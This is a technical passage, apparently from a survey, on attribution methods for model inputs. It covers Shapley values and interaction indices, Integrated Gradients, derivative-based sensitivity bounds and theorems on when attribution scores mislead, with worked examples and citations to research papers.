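- Faith-Shap, which Tsai and colleagues propose, also satisfies efficiency. Its scores are the ones that best predict the output for every selection of parts, under a particular weighting of the selections.

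A function that equals 1 only when three parts are all present shows the difference. With a maximum size of two, the formulas give:

| Index | Each single part | Each pair | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

Predictions from the Faith-Shap scores have half the total squared error of predictions from the Shapley–Taylor scores over the eight selections of parts. But the Faith-Shap scores are negative for parts that never lower the output, so even these scores don't directly measure the effect of adding or removing a part.

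Tsai and colleagues compare the indices on a task that needs at least two of 11 people. Each person adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair subtracts 0.1 because people sometimes fail to cooperate. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 to each person and −0.091 to each pair, close to the numbers that define the task. Shapley–Taylor gives zero to each person, because one person alone has a payoff of zero. It must divide the total payoff of 5.5 among the 55 pairs, so each pair gets +0.1, which suggests that people work better together. If each pair instead subtracts 0.2, the total is zero and so is every Shapley–Taylor score.

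Neither f nor g has an interaction among more than two inputs, so all three indices assign the pair 1 for f and 0 for g, which distinguishes the two functions.

### Measuring what the values leave out

Kumar and colleagues' Shapley residuals leave the Shapley values unchanged and add a warning about interactions. Each set of parts is a corner of a cube, and an edge joins it to each set with one more part. For part *i*, each edge that adds *i* gets the resulting change in the score, and every other edge gets 0. Least squares then gives the function on the corners whose differences along the edges come closest to these numbers. This function increases by exactly φ_i, the Shapley value of part *i*, from the empty set to the full set. Subtracting its differences from the numbers on the edges gives the Shapley residual of part *i*.

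The residual of part *i* is zero if *i* adds the same amount to every set, as both inputs to g do. For f, an input adds 0 or 1 depending on whether the other is already known, and each residual has a length of 1/2. Kumar and colleagues also define residuals for sets. They compare x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), for independent inputs that average zero. All the Shapley values are 1 for both functions. In the second function, x₂ and x₃ each have a nonzero residual but the residual of the pair is zero, so they interact only with each other.

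The full residual has one number for each edge, or 5,120 numbers for ten parts, so Kumar and colleagues summarize it by its relative length. When this value is large, an auditor can't treat a part's score as the effect of changing that part, and can't tell from the value which way the output would move. The exact method requires the score of every set of parts, so it isn't practical for a long prompt.

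A check that takes less computation follows from the framework of Fumagalli and colleagues, which classifies explanations by their reference distribution and by how much of the interactions they include. The "pure" effect of a part is the change from adding it when all the others are absent, and it contains no interactions. The "full" effect is the change from removing it when all the others are present, and it contains every interaction that involves the part. Shapley values are "partial" effects because they contain a fraction of each interaction. For variance, the measures corresponding to pure, partial and full effects are the first-order index, Shapley effect and total index.

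For f, each input has a pure effect of 0 and a full effect of 1. For g, both effects are 1/2. Computing either effect requires only two values of v, while computing an exact Shapley value requires all 2ⁿ. If a part's pure and full effects differ, it must interact with another part, but it may still interact when they are equal, because interactions can cancel.

Fumagalli and colleagues also tried this on a sentiment model with the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The pure effect of "but" was negative, while its Shapley value and full effect were positive because it has strong positive interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable". The word sounds slightly negative on its own, but in this sentence it reduces the effect of the complaint on the model's output.

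### The case for dividing credit

Shapley values can still be a reasonable way to divide credit fairly, even though they don't predict what happens when one input is removed. Suppose an answer requires two documents from different publishers, and someone has to divide a fee between them. An equal split is reasonable, even though removing either document would make the answer fail. If both documents contain the same fact, an equal split is still reasonable, but a split based on leave-one-out scores would give neither publisher anything.

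Shapley effects also have an advantage when inputs depend on each other. *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, the 2016 paper that named them, finds that first-order and total effects can then fail to measure sensitivity properly, even when used together. In the earlier example, where two words usually appear together and the output is 0.2A − B, the generalized indices of Chastaing and colleagues were −10% for A and 110% for B, while the Shapley effects are about 12% and 88%. Owen and Prieur explain that Shapley effects can't be negative, because knowing one more input never reduces the share of variance that someone can predict. Shapley effects also don't require every combination of inputs to be possible.

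The drawback is that an input can get credit without affecting the output. If the output in that example depends only on B, A still has a Shapley effect of 18%, because knowing A helps to predict B. Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe a dispute about whether this is a flaw. Such credit can reveal that a model uses a stand-in for a sensitive characteristic such as race, but it can also go to an input that the model doesn't use. Drawing the missing inputs independently of the known ones removes this credit, but it gives the model unrealistic combinations of inputs. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on real data but behaved differently on these artificial combinations, so that their SHAP values looked fair.

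Shapley values also depend on how the investigator divides the input into parts. Suppose that an answer requires two sentences, each with a Shapley value of 1/2. If the investigator splits the second sentence into halves and the model needs both, each of the three parts gets 1/3. The first sentence loses a third of its credit, although the prompt and the model are the same.

In a reply summarized by Herren and colleagues, Chen and others argue that the general approach is sound, but that users must work out which kind of Shapley value fits their problem. This is convincing when the user wants to divide a total and can defend the choice of members. When debugging, however, a developer usually wants to know what an edit would do. Herren and colleagues also cite a study in which many professional data scientists misinterpreted Shapley values, so the distinction is easy to miss in practice.

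### Shapley values with a language model

Two further problems arise with language models: their answers vary at random and each run is expensive. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examine both. Their output score is the similarity in meaning between the model's answer to a partial prompt and its answer to the complete one. They compare four ways to compute attributions:

| Method | Model calls for *n* parts | Calls for 10 parts |
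|---|---|---|
| Shapley values with a new answer each time | n · 2ⁿ | 10,240 |
| Shapley values with stored answers | 2ⁿ | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of *w* neighboring parts | 2^w · (n − w + 1) | 64 for w = 3 |
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 11 |

The formula uses the score of each partial prompt several times, sometimes adding it and sometimes subtracting it. If the model writes a new answer each time, these scores don't cancel exactly, and the Shapley values no longer add up to the right total. Storing one answer per partial prompt restores the exact sum and requires fewer model calls, but Naudot and colleagues warn that it can make the model look less random than it is. Each stored answer is still a random sample, even though that randomness no longer shows up in the total.

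The sliding window computes Shapley values for a few neighboring parts at a time and keeps everything outside the window in place. It violates efficiency and symmetry, and it brings back the problem with redundant text. For example, if the first and last sentences of a ten-sentence prompt state the same fact, no three-sentence window contains both, so neither gets credit for it.

Naudot and colleagues tested the methods on GPT-4.1 mini, which had to name a likely disease from a list of symptoms. They compared the other methods against the version with new answers. As the number of symptoms changed, the version with stored answers matched it most consistently, leave-one-out fluctuated the most, and a window of three was in between. The experiment covered short lists, and they present it mainly as an illustration. Computing exact values for 20 sentences would take about a million model calls.

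Herren and colleagues show that if no interaction involves more than two parts, Shapley values can be computed from just the complete prompt, the empty prompt, and the prompts with exactly one part present or exactly one missing. Each part's Shapley value is then the average of its pure and full effects, so 100 sentences need only 202 scores. SHAP's standard sampling scheme starts with these prompts. This method can fail when interactions involve more than two parts. In the simplified formula for the film review, it gives "never" a value of +0.12 instead of −0.04.

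### How Shapley values can predict worse than a constant

People sometimes use Shapley values as an additive surrogate. They start from the score of the empty prompt and add the value of each part that is present. Faithfulness then measures how well this sum predicts the score under random masks:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the prediction)/(variance of the score).

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SHAP values can have a negative R², citing results from the earlier SPEX paper. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative R² means the predictions are worse than always guessing the mean. The paper uses the LASSO, a regression that favors small and zero weights, as its additive baseline because it was much more faithful than SHAP.

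Three documents are enough to produce a negative R². Suppose the score is 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise. Each document has a Shapley value of 1/3, so the surrogate predicts 1/3 with one document and 2/3 with two, although the true score is 0 in both cases. Over the eight equally likely masks, the mean squared error is (3 × 1/9 + 3 × 4/9)/8 = 5/24. The variance of the true score is 7/64, so R² is about −0.90. The best additive surrogate has an R² of 3/7, or about 0.43.

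The fit is poor because of the efficiency property, which requires the Shapley values to add up to the difference in score between the complete and the empty prompt. That difference is 1, even though the score is 0 for every incomplete prompt. With ten required documents, the surrogate predicts about 0.5 for a typical mask while the true score is almost always 0, so R² falls to about −280. Adding the best constant to every prediction raises it only to about −25.

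Shapley values are the best additive fit for a different set of masks. Tsai and colleagues describe them as the solution to a weighted regression that must match the empty and complete prompts exactly. Among the other prompts, the regression gives the most weight to those with very few parts present or very few missing. For 100 parts, the prompts that keep exactly 50 get, in total, about a twenty-fifth of the weight given to the 100 prompts that keep only one. With fair-coin masks, about 96% of prompts keep between 40 and 60 parts, so R² mostly reflects prompts that the Shapley regression gives little weight.

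Giving every mask equal weight instead produces the Banzhaf values. Together with a suitable constant, these form the additive surrogate that best predicts the output when each input is kept or removed with equal probability. If three documents are all required, each has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, so the values add up to 3/4 and don't divide the full score. Estimation error may have lowered the reported R² further, since small errors in hundreds of word scores add up. A negative R² is a good reason not to use Shapley values to predict the effect of random masks, but it doesn't show that they divide the credit unfairly.

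## What can gradients say about the effect of an input?

A gradient consists of one partial derivative ∂f/∂x_i for each input number x_i, which is the rate at which the output score f changes when x_i changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. Calculating them all takes about as much computation as a few runs of the model, however long the prompt is. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) puts the upper limit at four to six evaluations of the function. Exact Shapley values for 20 sentences, by comparison, take about a million runs. Gradients require access to the model's weights, so investigators can't compute them for models that return only text.

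The other limitation is that a derivative describes only very small changes. Take the function

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂),

where each input runs from 0 (missing) to 1 (present). This is a continuous version of OR. At (1, 1) the inputs add up to 2, well above the cap of 1, so nudging either of them has no effect and both derivatives are 0. Deleting either input also changes nothing, but deleting both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Researchers call this flattening of the output saturation.

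Saturation can hide an input's effect even when no other input is involved. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although setting x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

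### Adding up gradients along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information. It moves in a straight line from x′ to the actual input x and averages the gradient along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x_i′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

For min(1, x₁ + x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0), the path consists of the points (α, α). Both derivatives are 1 until α reaches 1/2, where the output hits its cap, and 0 after that. Each derivative averages 1/2 along the path, so each input gets a score of 1/2.

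The two scores add up to 1, the full change in output from the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds in general. By the chain rule, the output changes along the path at the rate Σ(x_i − x_i′) · ∂f/∂x_i, and integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives f(x) − f(x′). The argument requires that the output never jumps. In practice, a computer approximates the integral by averaging over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise developers to check the sum and add points if it is not close enough to the correct total.

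Shapley values also give each input 1/2 here, but they use paths that restore one input at a time. The two methods disagree on min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input along the whole path. Shapley values give each input 1/2, because neither input produces any output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

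Integrated Gradients also depends on how the function behaves between "missing" (0) and "present" (1). The functions x₁x₂ and x₁²x₂ are equal whenever both inputs are 0 or 1, so masking inputs cannot distinguish them. But at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients assigns 1/2 to each input of x₁x₂, while for x₁²x₂ it assigns 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂.

### From derivatives to variance

Averaging derivatives over the whole range of inputs, instead of along one path, gives a link to the total index. Suppose that the inputs are independent and uniform on [0, 1], and let ν_i be the average of (∂f/∂x_i)² over all of them. Sobol’ and Kucherenko (2009), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices*, prove that

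total index of x_i ≤ ν_i / (π² · Var(f)).

The proof collects the terms of the variance decomposition that involve x_i into one function u. The other terms don't change with x_i, so f and u have the same derivative with respect to x_i, and u averages to zero over x_i. A classical inequality bounds the average square of a mean-zero function on [0, 1] by 1/π² times its average squared slope. Applying this to u and averaging over the other inputs gives the bound. The constant can't be improved, because the two sides of the inequality are equal for sin(π(x − 1/2)). For a normally distributed input, the input's variance replaces 1/π².

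For min(1, x₁ + x₂), each derivative is 1 on half of the square of possible inputs and 0 on the other half, so ν_i is 1/2. The output's variance is 1/18, which gives an upper bound of 0.91 on each input's total index. The true value is 0.6.

A gradient at a single point gives no such bound, because the slope at one point doesn't constrain the slope elsewhere. At (1, 1), the gradient is zero for both inputs, although each has a total index of 0.6. Sobol' and Kucherenko also prove a lower bound, but it requires the slope to have at least a certain size everywhere.

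A large gradient also does not imply a large effect. The function 0.01 · sin(1000x) has a slope of 10 at x = 0, but its output stays between −0.01 and 0.01. Even averaging the squared slope over all inputs is misleading here, since the resulting bound on the variance is about 100,000 times the true variance. In a milder example, Sobol' and Kucherenko construct a function of four inputs in which the first two have the same total index, 0.289, but average squared derivatives of 1.22 and 3.26. These averages would make the second input seem more important than the other three together.

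The bound is therefore better for ruling inputs out than for ranking them. For a standard test function with eight inputs, Kucherenko and Iooss report a bound of 0.051 for the fourth input, whose total index is 0.0105. A bound that low may be enough to justify ignoring the input. For the first input, the bound is 3.8, which is useless because no index can exceed 1.

With on/off masks, derivatives at the masked prompts don't bound anything, because the output may be flat near "present" and near "missing" and change only in between. But there is an exact replacement. Let Δ_i be the change in the output score when part *i* is switched on or off while the others stay as they are. With a fair coin, the score then takes two equally likely values that differ by Δ_i, so its variance is Δ_i²/4. Averaging over the other parts gives

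total index of part *i* = E[Δ_i²] / (4 · Var(f)).

An investigator can thus get total indices by deleting single parts from many randomly masked prompts, with no derivatives at all.

### Between two words there is no word

Tokens are discrete, so a prompt can't be changed by a slight amount. But the model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and gradient methods differentiate with respect to those numbers. This gives each token one derivative for every number in its embedding. A common way to reduce these to one score is to multiply each derivative by the corresponding number and add up the products. *ABLE* (2026) uses this method, called gradient × input, to score each token of a question for its effect on the log-probability of each possible answer. The score is a straight-line estimate of how much the log-probability would fall if the token's embedding shrank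 to zero.

An embedding of zeros isn't a token. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this but still recommend the zero embedding as a baseline for text, because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that left-to-right models never learn to treat a zero embedding as missing information. That paper uses a diffusion model that learned to fill in masked words, so its mask token can serve as the baseline. This solves the problem at the start of the path, but the middle is still unusual, because in this kind of training a position normally holds either the mask or a word, not a blend of the two.

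*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) notes that points on the straight line may be far from every real word. The gradients there may be poor evidence of how the model handles text. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) therefore replaces the line with a path whose points lie close to real words.

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) keeps the straight line from baseline to input but moves only one word at a time, holding the others at their true values. By completeness, the derivatives for that word then add up to the change in output from replacing it alone with the baseline. Apart from any later rescaling, this is a leave-one-out score, which one extra run of the model could measure. It also brings back the problem with redundancy, because both inputs of min(1, x₁ + x₂) get zero.

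Despite these objections, Integrated Gradients can still be useful in practice. *GrAInS* (2025) compared it with plain gradients and with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly perturbed copies of the input. Integrated Gradients was the most reliable of the three, both for language models and for models that also process images.

### Local slope or total contribution?

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that two reasonable demands on attribution scores conflict. They consider piecewise-linear functions, which follow one linear formula, w·x + b, in each region of the input space. Here w is a list of weights, one per input, and b is a constant. Networks built from ReLU functions have this form. A saliency map gives one score to each input, and the two demands are:

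- Weak dependence: within a region, the scores depend only on w and b, not on where in the region the input lies.
- Completeness: someone who knows the scores and the input can calculate the output. In a second version, they can calculate its difference from the output at a baseline, using the baseline's scores as well.

This definition of completeness is broader than the usual one because the scores don't have to add up to the output, as long as some formula recovers the output from them.

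The proof compares the number of scores with the number of parameters. With *n* inputs, the formula for a region has *n* weights and a constant, so n + 1 parameters in total. Under weak dependence, the *n* scores depend only on these parameters. Assuming the scores vary continuously with the parameters, *n* scores can't encode n + 1 freely varying numbers, so two different formulas must share the same scores. If the scores were also complete, both formulas would give the same output at every point in the region. Two linear formulas can do that only if their weights and constants are equal, which contradicts their being different.

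The gradient satisfies weak dependence but loses the constant. In the flat region of min(1, x₁ + x₂), it is (0, 0), just as it would be if the output there were 5 instead of 1. Integrated Gradients is complete but violates weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the scores are:

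| Input | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

At all three points, a small increase in x₁ raises the output three times as much as the same increase in x₂. Yet Integrated Gradients ranks x₂ first at (1.5, 1.5), because much of the path from the baseline lies in the region where x₂ has more influence. The gradient is therefore suited to predicting the effect of a small edit, and Integrated Gradients to accounting for the output's whole rise from the baseline.

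The conflict disappears in special cases. If no region has a constant term, as in a ReLU network without biases, the gradient × input scores add up to the output exactly. The conflict also disappears for the version with a baseline when the baseline and the input lie in the same region. Current language models are not exactly piecewise linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but their local slope can also differ greatly from the average slope along a path.

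Srinivas and Fleuret solve this by scoring the network's internal constants as well as its inputs. These "full gradients" satisfy both demands. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), they assign the whole output at (1, 1) to the constant 1 at the front and nothing to either input. This describes the formula correctly, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which part of a prompt mattered.

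### Second derivatives and interactions

A second derivative measures how the effect of one input changes as another input changes, so it can detect interactions. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, apply Integrated Gradients to its own scores and call the result Integrated Hessians. For two different inputs, the interaction is

Γ_ij = (x_i − x_i′)(x_j − x_j′) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ.

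These interactions and a main effect for each input add up to f(x) − f(x′). The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero except at the kinks, where they don't exist, so Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation.

As the approximation to min(1, x₁ + x₂) gets sharper, each main effect approaches 0.67 and the interaction approaches −0.17, which counts twice because Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁ are equal. The negative sign correctly indicates that the inputs are redundant, but the size of the interaction depends on the path. Comparing the four combinations of present and missing inputs instead gives −1.

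Janizek and colleagues compared two models on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify reviews, labeled it positive and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler network labeled it negative, and most of its interactions were negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". The researchers also found saturation, meaning that each negative adjective mattered less when several described the same film.

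For prompts, comparing the four combinations directly is usually simpler. In *How does this interaction affect me?*, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) describe the difference between them as the discrete counterpart of a mixed second derivative. The comparison doesn't require a smooth function or points between words, but the number of runs needed to cover all pairs grows with the square of the prompt's length.

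Several methods adapt gradients to language models that write from left to right. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik et al., 2026) combines second derivatives, the effect of masking each token, and a measure of how tokens influence one another across the model's layers. Pramanik and colleagues report more faithful attributions than existing methods on several models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) combines gradients with attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others.

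*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) varies the output score instead. One version explains a single logit, another the whole distribution over next tokens, and a third the model's confidence. In tests that removed tokens, the distribution and confidence versions did significantly better than established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. These two versions explain different quantities from a method that targets one logit, so they aren't just better estimates of the same thing.

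### When the model switches experts along the path

Completeness can fail if the output jumps as the embeddings move from the baseline to the real prompt. This can happen in OLMoE-1B-7B, the model in Nguyen's experiments, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Some of its layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. If the router switches experts along the path, the output may change abruptly, and gradients don't capture the jump. For example, if an output is 0 on the first half of the path and 1 on the second, the gradient is 0 on both halves, so the scores add up to 0 instead of 1, however many points the investigator uses.

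Nguyen measured the completeness residual, which is the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output, as a percentage of that change. The medians over 60 questions were 56% with 20 points on the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen fixed the experts to those the router picked for the real prompt, the median fell from 37% with 50 points to 17% with 200. Two other mixture-of-experts models behaved similarly in pilot tests. A programming error is an unlikely explanation, since the same code was accurate to within 0.001% on a linear model.

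Fixing the experts also means that the scores describe a model that can't reroute, whereas deleting words from a real prompt lets the router choose experts again.

The scores contained useful information even when the residual was large. When Nguyen removed the highest-scoring tokens first, the output score fell faster than with random orders for 91% of the output tokens tested. When Nguyen started without the tokens and restored the highest-scoring ones first, the method beat random orders for 78%. The size of the residual correlated only weakly with how well the ranking did (−0.26 and −0.22). Nguyen concludes that judging the method by completeness would reject useful rankings.

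Beating a random order is a weak test, and it checks only the order of the scores, not their sizes. Completeness is also easy to satisfy, since assigning the entire change in output to the first token of every prompt would leave a residual of zero. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods with completeness and one other common property can fail on questions about tiny changes that a plain gradient answers correctly.

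## Can correct attribution scores still mislead about what would change the output?

A method can compute its scores correctly, and the scores can add up as they should, without telling the user what a small change to the input would do. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for every attribution method with two properties, both of which SHAP and Integrated Gradients have:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the output and its baseline value. The baseline can be one fixed input or an average over many.
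- Linearity: if a model adds up separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function.

Together, these properties determine each input's score in such an additive model. The score is the value of that input's function at the actual input, minus the function's baseline value. The function's values elsewhere don't affect the score.

Suppose that an input t can take any value from 0 to 2, its actual value is 1, and the baseline is 0. Three functions then get the same score:

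| Function | Value at 0 | Value at 1 | Score | Effect of raising t slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | 1 | 1 | output rises |
| 3t up to t = 1/2, then 2 − t | 0 | 1 | 1 | output falls |
| 2t up to t = 1/2, then 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no change |

If the baseline is instead an average over values of t spread evenly from 0 to 2, even two straight lines with opposite slopes can get the same score. The functions t and 2 − t both equal 1 at t = 1 and both average 1 over that range, so both get a score of 0 at that point.

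The general proof works in the same way. It starts with two functions that behave in opposite ways in a small neighborhood of the actual input. Outside the neighborhood, it adds straight pieces to each function, at heights that give both the same baseline value. The proof assumes that the class of possible models includes such functions, as neural networks easily do. It also assumes that the inputs vary continuously or in fine steps, and that the baseline doesn't lie entirely inside the neighborhood, so that there is room for the extra pieces.

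Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone testing a hypothesis. The user sees the scores and must decide whether raising t raises or lowers the output. Sensitivity is the probability of answering "raises" when that is true, and specificity is the probability of answering "lowers" when that is true. Both are worst-case values over all the models in the class.

Suppose a user who sees a score of 1 answers "raises" with probability q. Both functions in the table have this score, so the first limits sensitivity to at most q and the second limits specificity to at most 1 − q. Their sum is then at most 1, which a user can reach by ignoring the scores and answering "raises" at random with probability q. In the worst case over a rich class of models, the scores are therefore no better than guessing.

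The result applies to some of the most common uses of attributions. A rejected loan applicant who wants to know which way to change a figure is asking about the first two rows of the table. A developer who wants to know whether a model relies on an irrelevant input is asking whether the third row applies. The score of 1 is correct in all three rows because the output is 1 higher than at the baseline, but that comparison doesn't answer either person's question.

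### Random polynomials and trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also look at a typical case. For simple polynomial models drawn at random, they prove that the score has the wrong sign for the effect of a small change with a probability between about 0.286 and 0.5. Guessing the sign by coin flip would be wrong half of the time.

How often the score and the slope at the actual input have opposite signs depends on how the models are drawn. For the polynomial at + bt², with a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1, the score is a + b and the slope is a + 2b. If a and b are drawn independently from the same normal distribution with a mean of zero, the signs differ in only about 10% of cases. When the baseline is an average, the signs can differ even for a straight line. If the output is t, the average is 1 and the actual input is 0.5, the score is −0.5, although raising t raises the output.

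Evidence from trained models is more relevant than either calculation. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the attributions for 20 examples with how the networks behaved. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for inputs near the original, did better in some comparisons. The theorem doesn't cover these three methods, because their scores don't have to add up to the difference from a baseline. They also measure the model's behavior close to the input, which is what the questions were about.

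So trained networks can come close to the worst case. Eight datasets are too few to estimate how often this happens, and networks that a team can train 80 times are presumably much smaller than current language models.

### Deleting a word is not a small change

Attribution scores for the functions in the table mislead because of how the functions behave between the baseline and the actual input, or beyond that input. A part of a prompt that is either present or missing has no other values. If "missing" is the baseline and the model is additive, a part's score is the output with the part minus the output without it, which is exactly the effect of deleting it. Complete and linear scores for such parts can therefore mislead about deletions only when the parts interact.

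For Shapley values, the "all present" terms of the Möbius transform give the size of the error. Deleting part *i* removes every term that contains it, while the Shapley value counts only 1/m of a term with *m* parts. The deletion effect therefore exceeds the Shapley value by

the sum over all sets S that contain *i* of a(S) × (1 − 1/m),

where a(S) is the weight of the term and *m* is the number of parts in S. If an answer requires ten sentences, deleting any one of them lowers the output by 1, but each has a Shapley value of 0.1.

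Scores can mislead about the effect of replacing one word with another, even without an interaction or a continuous scale. A score that compares "black" with a blank doesn't depend on the output for "white", so it gives no information about changing "black" to "white".

Interactions can mislead in very small cases. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two inputs that are each 0 or 1:

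| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

At (1, 1), changing the second input does nothing, while changing the first raises the output to 3/2. If all four combinations are equally likely, SHAP gives the first input a score of 0 and the second a score of 1/4. The first input's main effect of +1/4 cancels its half of a −1/2 interaction. A similar cancellation hid an input that mattered in the admissions rule described earlier. Here, SHAP also credits an input that can't change the output on its own.

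Variance-based indices don't correct this. The total index is 5/9 for the first input and 8/9 for the second, because the second has a large effect whenever the first is 0. These indices correctly describe the average over all four combinations, but someone who wants to change the output at (1, 1) needs to know about that one case. Létoffé and colleagues propose scoring sets of inputs by whether they preserve the output, instead of by the output's average value. Under such a rule, the second input gets a score of zero.

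### The best possible list of scores

When parts of the input interact, no set of scores can be added up to predict the effect of every deletion correctly, even if they are chosen for that purpose in place of Shapley values. Suppose the output is 1 when all the parts are present and 0 otherwise. Deleting any one part lowers the output by 1, so each part needs a score of 1. Adding the scores for two parts then gives a predicted drop of 2, but deleting both lowers the output by only 1.

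*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much error even the best list of attribution scores must have. For each set of deleted parts, the deletion error is the gap between the actual drop in output and the sum of those parts' scores. The insertion error is the corresponding gap when a set of parts is restored to an empty input. The total error is the sum of the errors for all 2^d sets of *d* parts. Finding the scores with the smallest total is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem, and solving a companion problem gives a lower limit on the total for every possible list of scores.

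The deletion theorem is about a single product, like the function that needs every part. A single product is easy to score for insertions, because giving every part a score of zero produces only one error, of 1, on the complete input. The insertion theorem therefore uses two overlapping products. The parts form three equal groups, and the output gains 1 if the first two groups are complete and another 1 if the last two are.

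The theorems give a lower limit for any given number of parts, but they don't establish how fast it grows. You et al. solved the problem numerically for 2 to 20 parts and fitted exponential curves to the results. In these fits, the total for d parts grows roughly like e^(0.665d) for deletions and e^(0.198d) for insertions. You et al. conjecture that these trends continue.

For deletions, a short argument proves exponential growth. The parts are interchangeable, so any reordering of a best list of scores is also a best list. Averaging all the reorderings can't increase the total error, because the error is a convex function of the scores. Some best list therefore gives every part the same score. For an even number of parts, 2/d is a best choice, and the total error is

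C(d, d/2) − 1,

where C(d, d/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the parts. This is 251 for ten parts and 184,755 for twenty.

However, the total grows because there are more sets to add up. The average error per set falls from 0.25 with ten parts to 0.18 with twenty and about 0.08 with a hundred. Most sets contain about half of the parts, and for those sets the scores correctly add up to about 1. The errors are large for very small and very large sets. These scores do best over all deletions, but they do badly when a single part is deleted, which is the change a developer is most likely to try. With twenty parts, each score is 0.1, so the predicted drop in output from deleting one part is 0.1, but the actual drop is 1.

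The insertion totals are even harder to interpret. For the two overlapping products, giving every part a score of zero produces a total error of 2 × 2^(d/3). With 18 parts, that is 128 over 262,144 sets, an average of less than 0.0005, even though the zero scores imply that no part matters.

Scoring groups of parts eliminates the error. A single product needs only one group, which loses its whole score if any member is missing. You et al. prove that an output with *m* such terms needs at most *m* groups. But a short list of groups isn't necessarily a short explanation, since the one group for a twenty-part product contains all twenty parts.

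### Does training produce such models?

The worst case is taken over every function in a rich class, and training may never produce most of them. Bilodeau and colleagues concede that training may give models some helpful structure, but it is unclear how much would be enough.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, assume that a user knows a class of functions containing the model and the model's prediction for one input. They call an explanation informative if it rules out even one previously possible pattern of predictions on other, randomly chosen inputs.

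SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, though it is informative for trees of limited depth. (A decision tree reaches its output through a series of threshold tests on the inputs.) A deep enough tree can match any finite set of predictions and still have the required SHAP values, because it can adjust its output in tiny regions that contain none of the sampled inputs. This holds for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more doesn't help when depth is unlimited.

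Plain gradients have the same weakness, although they are correct about infinitesimal changes. They are uninformative for functions whose slope is bounded but can change arbitrarily fast. They become informative if the slope can also change by at most β per unit of distance, because the straight-line prediction for a step of length *h* is then off by at most βh²/2. For example, if the slope is 1 and β is 2, any step shorter than 1 in the upward direction is certain to raise the output. A user who doesn't know β can't be sure what any step will do.

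A limit on curvature also helps complete methods. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider scores that are complete and linear and give zero to any input that never matters. If the model is smooth and its inputs lie between 0 and 1, each score equals the gradient times the input's distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. The combined size of the remainders is at most

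L × d × M / 2,

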